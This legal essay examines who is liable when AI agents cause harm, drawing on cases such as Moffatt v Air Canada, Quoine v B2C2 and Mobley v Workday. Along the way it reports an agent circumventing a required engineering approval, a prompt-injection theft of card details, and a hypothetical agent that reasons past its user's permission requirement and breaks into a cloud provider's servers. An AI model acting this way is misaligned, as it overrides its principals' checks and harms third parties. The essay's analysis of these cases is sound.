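# Accountability of AI agent providers for the actions their agents take

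## Who stands behind an AI agent?

An AI agent is software, usually running on a language model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and schedule meetings, and individuals use them to shop and book travel. An agent can cost its user money by deleting the wrong files or buying the wrong ticket, and it can also harm people who never agreed to deal with it. The law has to determine who is responsible for the harm: the company that built and sold the agent (the provider), the company that trained the underlying model, the business that deployed the agent, the person who gave it the task, or an outsider who tricked it.

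Few courts have ruled on the question. Lawyers mostly reason from older rules about contracts, negligence and defective goods, and they disagree about how far those rules reach. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by a senior English judge, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). Its view does not bind any court, though courts have often cited its earlier statements on other technologies. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps, especially for the companies that develop the models. Many legal scholars go further and hold that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law, a position that Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls technological exceptionalism.

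### How an agent works

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty people from the country's legal community in spring 2026 to study accountability for the actions of AI agents. They came from universities, law firms, banks, government, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), notes that experts have no agreed definition of an agent. Most agents are nevertheless built in a similar way. A language model does the planning. The provider gives the model standing instructions on what the agent is for and what it must avoid, along with tools, which are programs for jobs such as searching the web, changing a database or running code. Permissions determine which accounts and files those tools can reach.

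The user then states a goal. The model reads the goal together with the instructions, picks a step and names the tool for it. The tool carries out the step and returns a result. The model reads the result and picks the next step, and this continues until the agent finishes or stops to ask. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into parts, chooses a destination, searches for rooms within the budget, books the flights and hotel through a web browser and saves the boarding passes to the traveller's phone. The hotel may have its own agent, with which the traveller's agent negotiates the price.

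An agent differs from a chatbot, which produces text that a person then uses or ignores. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts how New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. A worker could lose money only if an employer acted on that advice. An agent with access to the payroll could make the deduction itself, possibly without anyone checking it first.

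How much damage an agent can do depends largely on its tools and permissions. Some personal assistants, such as OpenClaw, have broad access to the user's device by default. The tools are usually deterministic (the same input gives the same output), and an expert can examine their code. The model is much harder to predict. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists several weaknesses, including that a model's behaviour can change when a user rewords a request without altering its meaning. Some of IMDA's group made the legal point that, given this unpredictability, whoever chose to give the agent a browser or a payment card arguably accepted the risk of unexpected behaviour.

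### The chain of parties

A single agent is often the work of several companies. IMDA distinguishes seven kinds of party, which it offers as rough types and not as legal definitions. Its "system provider" is the provider in the sense used above. (The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, uses "provider" more widely and includes developers of models.)

| Party | Role | What it controls | What it does not control |
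|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Training data and methods, safety tests, limits on unsafe output, permitted uses | How others adapt, instruct and use the model |
| Tool provider | Supplies the tools that the agent calls | The tool's code, security and access limits | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
| Platform provider | Runs a platform on which others build agents | Terms of use, the models and applications on offer, platform security | The agents that customers build, and their use |
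| Provider | Builds the agent and offers it to others | Standing instructions, choice of tools, sequence of steps, features for human approval | How the deployer uses the agent, and the quality of the deployer's data |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own business | Permissions, choice of task, human oversight, staff policies | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The request, monitoring, approval at set points | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
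| Third party | Has no contract with those behind the agent | Very little, beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy | Every decision made along the chain |

One company may fill several of these roles. A model developer that sells its own agent to the public is also a provider, and a business that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer. The chain can also be divided differently. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, a lawyer who belonged to the Taskforce's expert group, reports that the Taskforce's legal statement lists six participants, including data providers and hosting suppliers, and has no separate category for deployers.

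Model developers shape an agent's basic behaviour but cannot see most of the settings in which it will work, while deployers and users tend to know the setting but can do little about that behaviour. The Law Commission gives a medical example of this problem. A healthcare provider orders a diagnostic system from a contractor, the contractor adapts another company's model, and a specialist firm prepares the data. The healthcare provider can stop using the system at any time but may have had little say in its design. The data firm has no contact with patients, but its work may have determined how the system reads a scan. Under English law, the healthcare provider clearly owes its patients a duty of care, but it is far less clear what the data firm or the model developer owes them.

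### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday talk, "who is responsible" can refer to three overlapping ideas. Moral responsibility concerns blame and depends on what someone knew, intended and could have done differently. Accountability is a duty to customers, regulators or the public to explain what happened, correct it and bear the consequences. Legal liability is narrower. It applies when a particular rule allows a court to punish a person or company, or order them to pay.

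Nobody at City Hall programmed the MyCity chatbot to give wrong answers, so it is hard to find an individual to blame. The city could still have to explain and correct the answers. Whether it would also owe money to a worker who lost tips depends on the legal rule that the worker can invoke.

No one can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person, and only legal persons can own property, make contracts, owe duties, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons even though they have no minds of their own, so Waltermann, writing in *Technology and Regulation*, rejects the argument that AI cannot bear legal responsibility because it is not a "real agent". Lawmakers could give software legal personality too. The Law Commission discusses this as a potentially radical reform but doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. Without such a reform, a court judgment against an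 agent would also be worthless, because the agent owns nothing with which to pay. Liability therefore has to move "upstream" to a person or company, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* puts it.

An AI agent is not automatically an agent in the legal sense, even if it does similar work. In law, an agent is someone who has authority to act for another, the principal, and both must agree to the relationship, which software cannot do.

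Some AI agents have no suitable person or organisation behind them to hold accountable. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an accountable owner, a scheme modelled on medieval English animal law. In Farrar's account, a city chatbot is a Pomeranian, which is low-risk and has a clear owner, and a system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which is dangerous but also has an owner. An openly available model that thousands of developers have copied and changed is a fox, because no single organisation looks after every version. Wolves are high-risk agents that no identifiable person controls, such as a future network of agents that earn money and create more agents.

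The Law Commission calls it a "liability gap" when an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable. It says such a gap is not necessarily a fault in the law, since people and companies also cause harm for which nobody has to pay. The question is whether the result is acceptable given the purposes of liability.

### Three ways an agent causes harm

Much depends on how the agent's conduct relates to its instructions.

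An agent can cause harm while following its instructions. The Law Commission says that agents of rival firms might collude on price without the firms' knowledge. For example, if two competing hotels each told an agent to get the best price for their rooms, the agents could collude to keep prices high. Each agent would be pursuing the goal it was given, and the guests would pay too much. IMDA's group thought that when an agent does what it was told, courts can look through it to the person who gave the instruction. It is harder to decide whether that person should have expected the harm.

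An agent can also go beyond its instructions. *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026) mentions a newspaper report about an Australian whose agent improperly moved him up the queue for gym classes. IMDA's group heard of a more serious incident at a software company, where an agent had repaired a fault in its code. Releasing the repair required approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval step. Nobody intended these acts, so a court cannot easily tie them to a human decision.

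Finally, an outsider can deceive the agent. The traveller's agent from the earlier example might open a hotel's web page where a criminal has hidden text telling it to send the traveller's card details to an address. The agent may obey as though the traveller had asked. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The criminal is plainly at fault, but the traveller may never learn who it was. People then look to the companies that could have made the agent harder to fool.

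These situations can be hard to tell apart. Writing instructions for every possible circumstance is impractical, as Gabison and Xian point out, and it is often debatable whether an agent broke an instruction or filled a gap in one. Andrew's agent, for example, may have had no rule about queues. A deceived agent can also look disobedient until someone finds the hidden text that deceived it.

### The legal routes

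The companies along the chain can settle in advance, by contract, who bears which loss. A contract generally binds and protects only those who made it, so it seldom helps a third party.

A person or company is liable for negligence if they owed the victim reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a type of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Negligence is the main legal claim for a victim who has no contract with anyone in the chain of parties behind the agent.

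Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, in principle without proof of carelessness. Whether it covers AI agents depends on whether software counts as a product. Pure software is unlikely to count under the current UK statute, but the EU's new directive covers AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer can be for an employee's. According to Whittaker, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system under English law because it is not a legal person, but an employer can be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using one.

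In public enforcement, a regulator or other public body uses an order, a fine or a lawsuit to enforce a statute against a company, whether or not a victim sues. Many consumer protection and data protection laws apply to a company's conduct whatever technology it uses, so a company cannot avoid them by acting through an AI agent.

Most criminal offences require proof of a state of mind such as knowledge or intent. Because an AI agent has no legal personality, prosecutors must prove that a human had that state of mind or find a rule that attributes it to a company.

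That last requirement can defeat a prosecution. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors and learns that false statements sell more investments. No employee reads the messages before they go out. To convict the company of making misleading statements, prosecutors would have to show that it knew the statements were false, or that it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. Both could be hard to prove if the company had tested the system and had no particular reason to expect false statements.

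### What liability is for

IMDA's group agreed on four considerations for choosing among these rules. The first is accountability, here in the narrower sense that the loss should fall on those who took on an obligation or were at fault. The second is compensation, which should restore victims as far as possible to their earlier position. The third is deterrence, since liability should make careless conduct expensive. The group weighed these three against a fourth, innovation, because heavy rules may hold back a technology that is still developing quickly.

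Agents make these aims harder to achieve together. Cost or trade secrecy will often keep the facts from coming out, and even when all the facts are known, it may be unclear how to divide the blame among a model developer, a provider and a deployer. The group found it hardest to say what should happen when every company in the chain has taken sensible precautions and the agent still does something harmful that nobody predicted. A rule based on fault then leaves the victim with the loss, while a rule that puts compensation first makes a company pay even though it was not careless.

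## Is a business bound by what its agent says and does?

Suppose a broadband company buys a sales agent from a provider and puts it in its website's chat window. The company instructs the agent to renew as many expiring contracts as it can and to offer no discount above 15%. One customer hesitates because she may move house. The agent offers her 10% off and tells her that she can cancel at any time without charge. In fact the contract runs for a year, and leaving early costs $200. She renews and moves out three months later, and the company bills her for the fee.

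The agent pursued its goal and kept to its discount limit, and no outsider interfered with it. Nobody at the company wrote the false sentence or saw it before the customer did. The customer will normally turn first to the broadband company, the deployer, because her contract is with it. She can ask a court to hold the company to the cancellation right that the agent described, or she can claim compensation because she relied on a false statement. Either claim requires attribution, which means that the court treats the agent's statement as the company's own.

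### Authority without a human agent

If a human salesperson had made the promise, a lawyer would start with the law of agency, which makes a principal responsible for what an agent is authorised to do. The US law firm FKKS expects American courts to approach AI agents in much the same way, by asking whether the business behind the software authorised the conduct.

An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has indicated it may do. With software, evidence of that authority could include an explicit command, a permission setting, or the principal's habit of letting the agent perform a kind of task without stepping in. The broadband company expressly authorised discounts of up to 15%. The job of selling renewals probably implies authority to explain the contract, but hardly to misdescribe it.

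Apparent authority exists when something the principal did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. A company that puts a sales agent in its own chat window gives customers good reason to believe this, and they cannot see the agent's instructions. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. If the broadband company read the chat log and kept collecting the customer's payments under the renewal, she could argue that it had ratified the promise.

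These rules fit software imperfectly. Software cannot consent to act for a principal, and actual authority depends partly on how the agent reasonably understood its instructions, a test that has no obvious meaning for a language model. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends on the company's conduct and the customer's belief.

A customer can also sue a human agent. A salesperson who lies can be liable alongside the employer, and one who acts without authority may have to compensate the customer if the principal is not held liable. The customer cannot sue an AI agent, so if a court released the broadband company because the agent had exceeded its authority, she could pursue only the provider, with which she has no contract.

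IMDA's group discussed agency rules only briefly before turning to contract and negligence. Courts have also mostly used more direct reasoning than agency law, treating a false statement as part of what the company itself published, or the software as the tool the company used to make a contract.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) reaches the same result on policy grounds. A company is liable for errors in summaries written by people it hires, and it must honour contracts that a human agent signs in its name. If using software let the company avoid both obligations, it would have a financial reason to replace its staff beyond the software's lower price.

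### False statements to customers and about strangers

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to Toronto. The chatbot stated that a traveller could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The same message linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the refund within days. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

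The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

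Moffatt is weaker authority than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It filed no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers therefore found a lack of reasonable care without any evidence about testing or monitoring. A deployer with good records of its testing and monitoring might defeat a negligence claim on similar facts. Those records would help the broadband company much less if its customer sued for breach of contract, because a company is generally liable for breaking a contractual promise however careful it was.

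In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May that became public in June, a Munich regional court ruled on the summaries that Google's AI places above its search results. The claimants, a publishing house and its subsidiary, had never used the software. When someone began typing the publisher's name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting summary affirmed that there was a scam, described supposed frauds such as subscription traps, and tied the publishers to unrelated businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

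Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information and had to act only once someone notified it of an obvious violation. German courts had accepted this limit for ordinary search results. The Munich judges refused to extend it, because the AI had combined material from several websites into a statement that none of them contained. They attributed the statement to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because Google alone could influence its algorithms. In their view, it did not matter that a careful reader could follow the links and discover the error. The judges also worried that the publishers would otherwise lack protection, since they could not sue the linked websites for something those websites had never stated.

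The court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not award damages. German law allows such an injunction without proof of fault but usually requires fault for damages, so the ruling does not establish that Google would have to compensate the publishers. A Google spokesperson told Xpert.Digital that the company disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

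Google both built the AI and offered it to the public, so both of the court's reasons applied to Google. In the broadband example, they apply to different companies. The broadband company offers the agent to customers, while the provider and the model developer have most of the influence over how it forms its sentences. A court following the Munich reasoning could hold the broadband company responsible for offering the agent, but the reasoning about influence would give the customer an argument against the provider and the model developer.

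### Contracts that no human has read

The broadband company might also argue that no contract with free cancellation was ever formed, because nobody at the company knew of that term, let alone agreed to it. Courts settled much of this question before language models existed. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the motorist accepts by paying. In 2007 the English High Court applied similar reasoning to software that priced and issued insurance policies. The insurers had agreed to the criteria in advance, so each policy bound them even when they did not know it existed.

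In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, puts the principle into statute. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to an action without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with an individual, as the sales agent did with the customer.

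The Act also has a rule on errors, but it mainly protects people who make a mistake while dealing with a machine. Suppose the customer had selected a two-year contract when she wanted one year, and the agent had given her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She could avoid the effect of the error if she promptly notified the company, took reasonable steps to return what she had received and had not benefited from it. The company cannot remove this protection through its standard terms. A business whose own agent makes the mistake gets no similar protection under the rule and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

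#### Whose knowledge counts

Under that general law, a party can usually escape a contract if it was mistaken about a term and the other party knew. This rule is hard to apply when neither party was present when the contract was made. The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where the trading firm B2C2 used software to place orders automatically. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange showed too few orders for the software to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which then stopped generating new orders. As the number of orders fell, Quoine's system registered that two customers who had borrowed to trade might be unable to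 repay. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that the trades were binding contracts and that Quoine had broken its own agreement by cancelling them, but they rejected B2C2's separate claim for breach of trust. Both sides' programs were deterministic and had run as written. The two customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, which the majority did not regard as a mistake about the terms of the trades. Even a mistake about the terms would have mattered only if B2C2 had known of it. Because a deterministic program does only what its programmer has told it to do, the majority looked to the programmer's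 state of mind. They asked whether Boonen had written the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and intending to profit from that. He had not, and the trial judge found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it artificial to assess a trade by what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trade. He thought the answer was plain, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades. In his view, people who entrust their dealings to computers do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

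IMDA's group left open whether the majority's approach extends to AI agents. A language model may choose something that neither its programmer nor its user considered, so a court looking for the programmer's intention could find none. Those who control the agent could also use its unpredictability to deny responsibility. Mance's test avoids both problems but makes the law somewhat less certain, because businesses would not know whether a deal was safe until a judge had decided what was commercially reasonable.

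The majority's reasoning does carry over well in one respect, because the judges also considered what the programmer, or the person running the program, learned between the programming and the contract. If the broadband company learned from complaints that its agent was misdescribing cancellation rights, but left it running because renewals were up, a customer who signed later could argue that the company knew. That would strengthen any claim in which knowledge matters, including fraud.

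#### An international template

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN's trade law commission UNCITRAL adopted in 2024, covers both AI systems and deterministic ones. It is a template with no legal force until a state enacts it. Its attribution rule lets the parties agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. Without an agreement, they are attributed to the person who uses the system to take those actions, here the broadband company and not the provider.

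Under the Model Law, the other party also cannot rely on an action if the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, this. This rule is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's. The broadband company would gain little from the rule, because free cancellation is a common selling point and the customer had no reason to be suspicious. The result would probably differ if the agent had promised her free broadband for life.

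These rules are harder to apply when the customer also uses an agent. FKKS notes that when a consumer's agent accepts a website's terms, it is uncertain whether the consumer had notice of them or gave informed consent. Separate rules apply when a deceived agent makes a payment.

### From the deployer to the vendor

The provider of the sales agent made no contract with the customer and did not appear in the chat under its own name. A lawsuit over hiring software suggests one way to hold such a provider liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was repeatedly rejected. He sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue the employers.

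The main US statutes on employment discrimination define an employer to include the employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of a traditional hiring task, deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance, and that Workday used its AI to do it. This theory treats Workday, not its software, as the legal agent. Because a company can consent to act for someone else, the theory avoids the main difficulty with treating software as an agent.

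No court has decided whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims against the company. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reported that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose a Californian company to the laws of every other state and of foreign countries.

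The dispute is now largely about whether applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of people. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In its filings, it stresses that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each employer switches them on and configures them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on the age group. A win for Workday at that hearing would split one large case into many individual ones, but it would not overturn the agent theory.

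The broadband customer could use only part of that theory. Her complaint is about a false statement, so she cannot use the definition of an employer in discrimination law. She would have to rely on the general rule that an agent is liable for its own wrongs, even when it commits them for a principal. Her argument would be stronger if the provider ran the AI agent day to day and handled renewals as a service, and weaker if it had only licensed software that the broadband company set up and operated. She would also have to show that the provider itself had wronged her, most likely by designing or testing the AI agent carelessly.

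### The defence that the AI acted on its own

Air Canada's argument is unlikely to succeed in California. Since 1 January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the whole chain, so the broadband company, the provider and the model developer could not defend themselves by saying that the agent had made up the cancellation right by itself. A newer Connecticut law, SB 5, is narrower. According to Mills, since October 2026 it has prevented employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

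AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new claim. The customer must still prove every element of her case, and defendants keep their other defences. They can present evidence that their conduct did not cause the loss, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. The broadband company might show that she had read the correct terms before renewing and had not relied on the agent. The provider might show that the broadband company had loaded an outdated fee list. The statute does not specifically address harm caused by several agents interacting.

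"The agent did this by itself" is not a defence, but "no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do this" may be one. Courts will have trouble separating the two because a defendant can often describe the same events either way. The distinction should matter little in the renewal case, because a company that rewards an agent only for renewals can expect it to make the contract sound better than it is, much as it would expect of a salesperson on commission. Foreseeability is a more serious obstacle to liability when the agent does something far removed from its task.

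### Does liability follow the instruction?

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), likened AI agents to tools. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson regarded human-like descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, reports that he also rejected talk of agents that "break loose". Ferguson said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, the logs later showed the systems carrying out instructions. Hennis summarises the position as liability that follows the instruction. Ferguson's conference remarks do not bind the FTC or any court.

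*Quoine* comes closest to supporting the idea. B2C2's software did what Boonen had programmed it to do, and the majority looked to his intentions to decide whether the trades should stand. Even in that case, the two customers on the losing side had not instructed anyone to buy ether at 250 times the market price. The exchange's system bought it for them under rules that came with their loans, and the majority still upheld the contracts.

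The idea fits the other cases poorly. Nobody told Air Canada's chatbot to misstate the refund policy. In the Munich case, whoever typed the search gave the AI its immediate instruction, yet the court held Google responsible. In *Mobley*, employers configure the software and set the requirements for each job, but the vendor may still be liable. In each of these decisions, a company used the software in its own business and had some control over it.

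In the renewal example, the broadband company's responsibility depends on what counts as the instruction. If the instruction was to maximise renewals, the company gave it and is responsible for what followed. But if only an instruction to make the particular statement counts, nobody gave one, and the company could use its own vagueness as an excuse. Ferguson's formula is a good answer to the claim that an agent is an independent actor, but it does not determine who is liable for steps that the instruction doesn't specify.

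The FTC could act against the broadband company without settling that point. The federal ban on deceptive business practices does not require proof of intent to deceive, so a misleading statement about cancellation fees could be enough. The provider would probably be a harder target under Ferguson. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, which made an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for deception that other people might commit with a general-purpose tool. The FTC withdrew the order in 2025, when Ferguson was chair.

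## When is a provider negligent?

The broadband customer had a contract with the company whose agent misled her. A victim who has no contract with anyone in the chain usually has to claim in negligence and must prove four elements, each of them more likely true than not:

- Duty of care: the law required the defendant to take reasonable care not to harm people in the claimant's position.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken.
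- Causation: the breach caused the claimant's loss.
- Remoteness: the loss was of a type that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

A company is liable for negligence only if it owed the victim a duty and failed to take reasonable care. American states phrase and apply these elements differently, according to Lawfare, but all look for undue carelessness.

English courts do not appear to have applied negligence law to an AI failure yet. The fullest guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers AI in general, but only unintended harm. The Singapore discussion paper is narrower and works through one hypothetical case about an agent in detail.

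### Alice's assistant

Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Its terms of use allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. They also warn that the agent may act unexpectedly, and they make users responsible for whatever it does.

Alice uses the assistant. She keeps her name, phone number and card details, with a spending limit, in a document hosted by the cloud company Z, and gives the agent a secure link to it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase or opening sensitive data she has not already cleared.

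One day she asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, which its service agreement allows, so the agent cannot open her document. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get the data, even though Z's security meets the usual industry standard. The break-in prolongs the outage and costs Z money. It also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

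Before the break-in, the model had written in its reasoning that the step was high-impact and needed Alice's permission. It then wrote that she was asleep and that the class might soon be full.

Alice did not ask for a break-in and no outsider deceived the agent, so the agent went beyond its instructions. Z and the customers whose data leaked want compensation. They could sue Alice, Company Y, the developer of the model, or the company that supplied the browser-control tool.

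### A duty to strangers

IMDA's group generally agreed that carelessness by any of these parties could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. For a duty of care, Singapore's courts also require proximity, a sufficiently close and direct relationship between claimant and defendant. They then consider whether policy reasons count against a duty. The group doubted that Y was close enough to Z or to the people whose files leaked, even if Y was best placed to prevent the break-in. Finding that Y was close enough could mean that it owed a duty to the world at large.

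Some members thought that a provider's control over its agent could establish the missing proximity. A company that decides how and where an agent works should arguably consider potential victims when making those decisions. Providers also intend people to use their products at scale, and customers expect providers to keep fixing security flaws. The group accepted that a duty based on these facts would need limits but did not propose any.

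Z probably has a better argument than its customers, because Alice gave the agent a link to Z's service, and Y could expect an assistant of this kind to log in to such services every day. Y had no comparable connection with Z's customers, who only stored files on the same servers.

English courts approach a new situation by comparing it with decided cases. One of the Taskforce's examples is a radiologist who uses AI to read scans. The radiologist owes the patient a duty with or without the software. The company that built the scanning tool may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds that the Taskforce used *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a 1995 Canadian case, as an example of liability split between a doctor and the supplier of a medical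 product.

A scanning tool has one use and an obvious class of potential victims, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses and no obvious class of victims. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee. Y's assistant falls between the two, because Y chose to sell it for everyday errands, but those errands could lead it to almost any website.

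A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that, according to the statement, a developer that has sent out updates to deal with risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care. The Taskforce cites a 2023 decision in which the English Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers who controlled and updated cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners. This approach seems to punish responsible behaviour, but A&O Shearman doubts that it will discourage many updates, because a company that leaves a known flaw in place makes harm more likely and will look careless if a court finds a duty anyway.

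Y might also rely on its warning that users are responsible for the agent. IMDA's group thought a disclaimer could limit a duty of care or prevent one from arising. Y could make that argument more easily against Alice, who accepted the terms, than against Z, which never saw them.

### Losses that are only financial

Even if Y was close enough to Z, the claim could fail because of the type of loss. A financial loss is purely economic when it does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that, for such losses, English negligence law requires a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* reports the Taskforce's view that claims for economic loss caused by AI will generally involve either professional negligence or false statements,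 such as those made by a chatbot.

The 1972 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* illustrates the rule. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped work at a steel factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the further batches it could have processed if the power had stayed on, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

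Z's lost business resembles those further batches, unless a court treated the disrupted servers as damaged property. The customers lost money to fraudsters, also without physical injury or property damage. None of them had dealt with Y or relied on anything Y had told them. An English court could therefore reject all their claims against Y, however badly Y had tested its agent. If the outage had cut off a hospital's records and a patient had received the wrong drug, the patient's injury would be physical and this obstacle would not arise.

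The Singapore paper does not discuss pure economic loss as a separate obstacle. Singapore's courts have applied a single test for duty of care to every kind of damage since *Spandeck*, a 2007 decision the paper relies on. Z would still have to establish proximity, but the court would not start from a general rule against Z's claim.

American courts are divided. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania let employees of the hospital group UPMC sue it for negligence over purely financial losses after hackers stole their records. UPMC had collected and stored the data, so the decision would help Z's customers more against Z than against Y, which never held their files.

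Ramakrishnan, an American legal scholar, gives a qualified defence of negligence as a way to govern the models that agents run on. His article describes tort law, which includes negligence, as society's most general legal mechanism for governing serious risks of physical injury. But assistants that book, buy and manage files mostly put money and data at risk, and negligence protects strangers least against those losses.

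### What each party should have done

If a court did find a duty, it would compare what each party did with what a reasonable party in the same position would have done. IMDA's group started from what each party controlled, because nobody can be careless about something they had no power to change.

| Party | What it controlled in Alice's case | What reasonable care could have required |
|---|---|---|
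| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on unsafe output | Train the model to follow instructions; build in barriers to illegal or harmful acts; tell Y about remaining weaknesses, such as how often the model asks for confirmation |
| Tool provider | The software that clicks and types in the browser | Keep the tool secure and working, as it did; possibly block websites known to be harmful |
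| Company Y (provider) | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval features | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and how readily it takes illegal or unsafe steps; add safeguards if the results are poor; give Alice a way to supervise it; disclose remaining risks |
| Alice (user) | Her request, the data she shared, monitoring | Tell the agent to ask before sensitive steps, as she did; possibly watch it work |
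| Z | The security of its servers | Take industry-standard security measures, as it did; possibly add protection against agents in particular |
| Z's other customers | Where they stored their documents | Nothing further |

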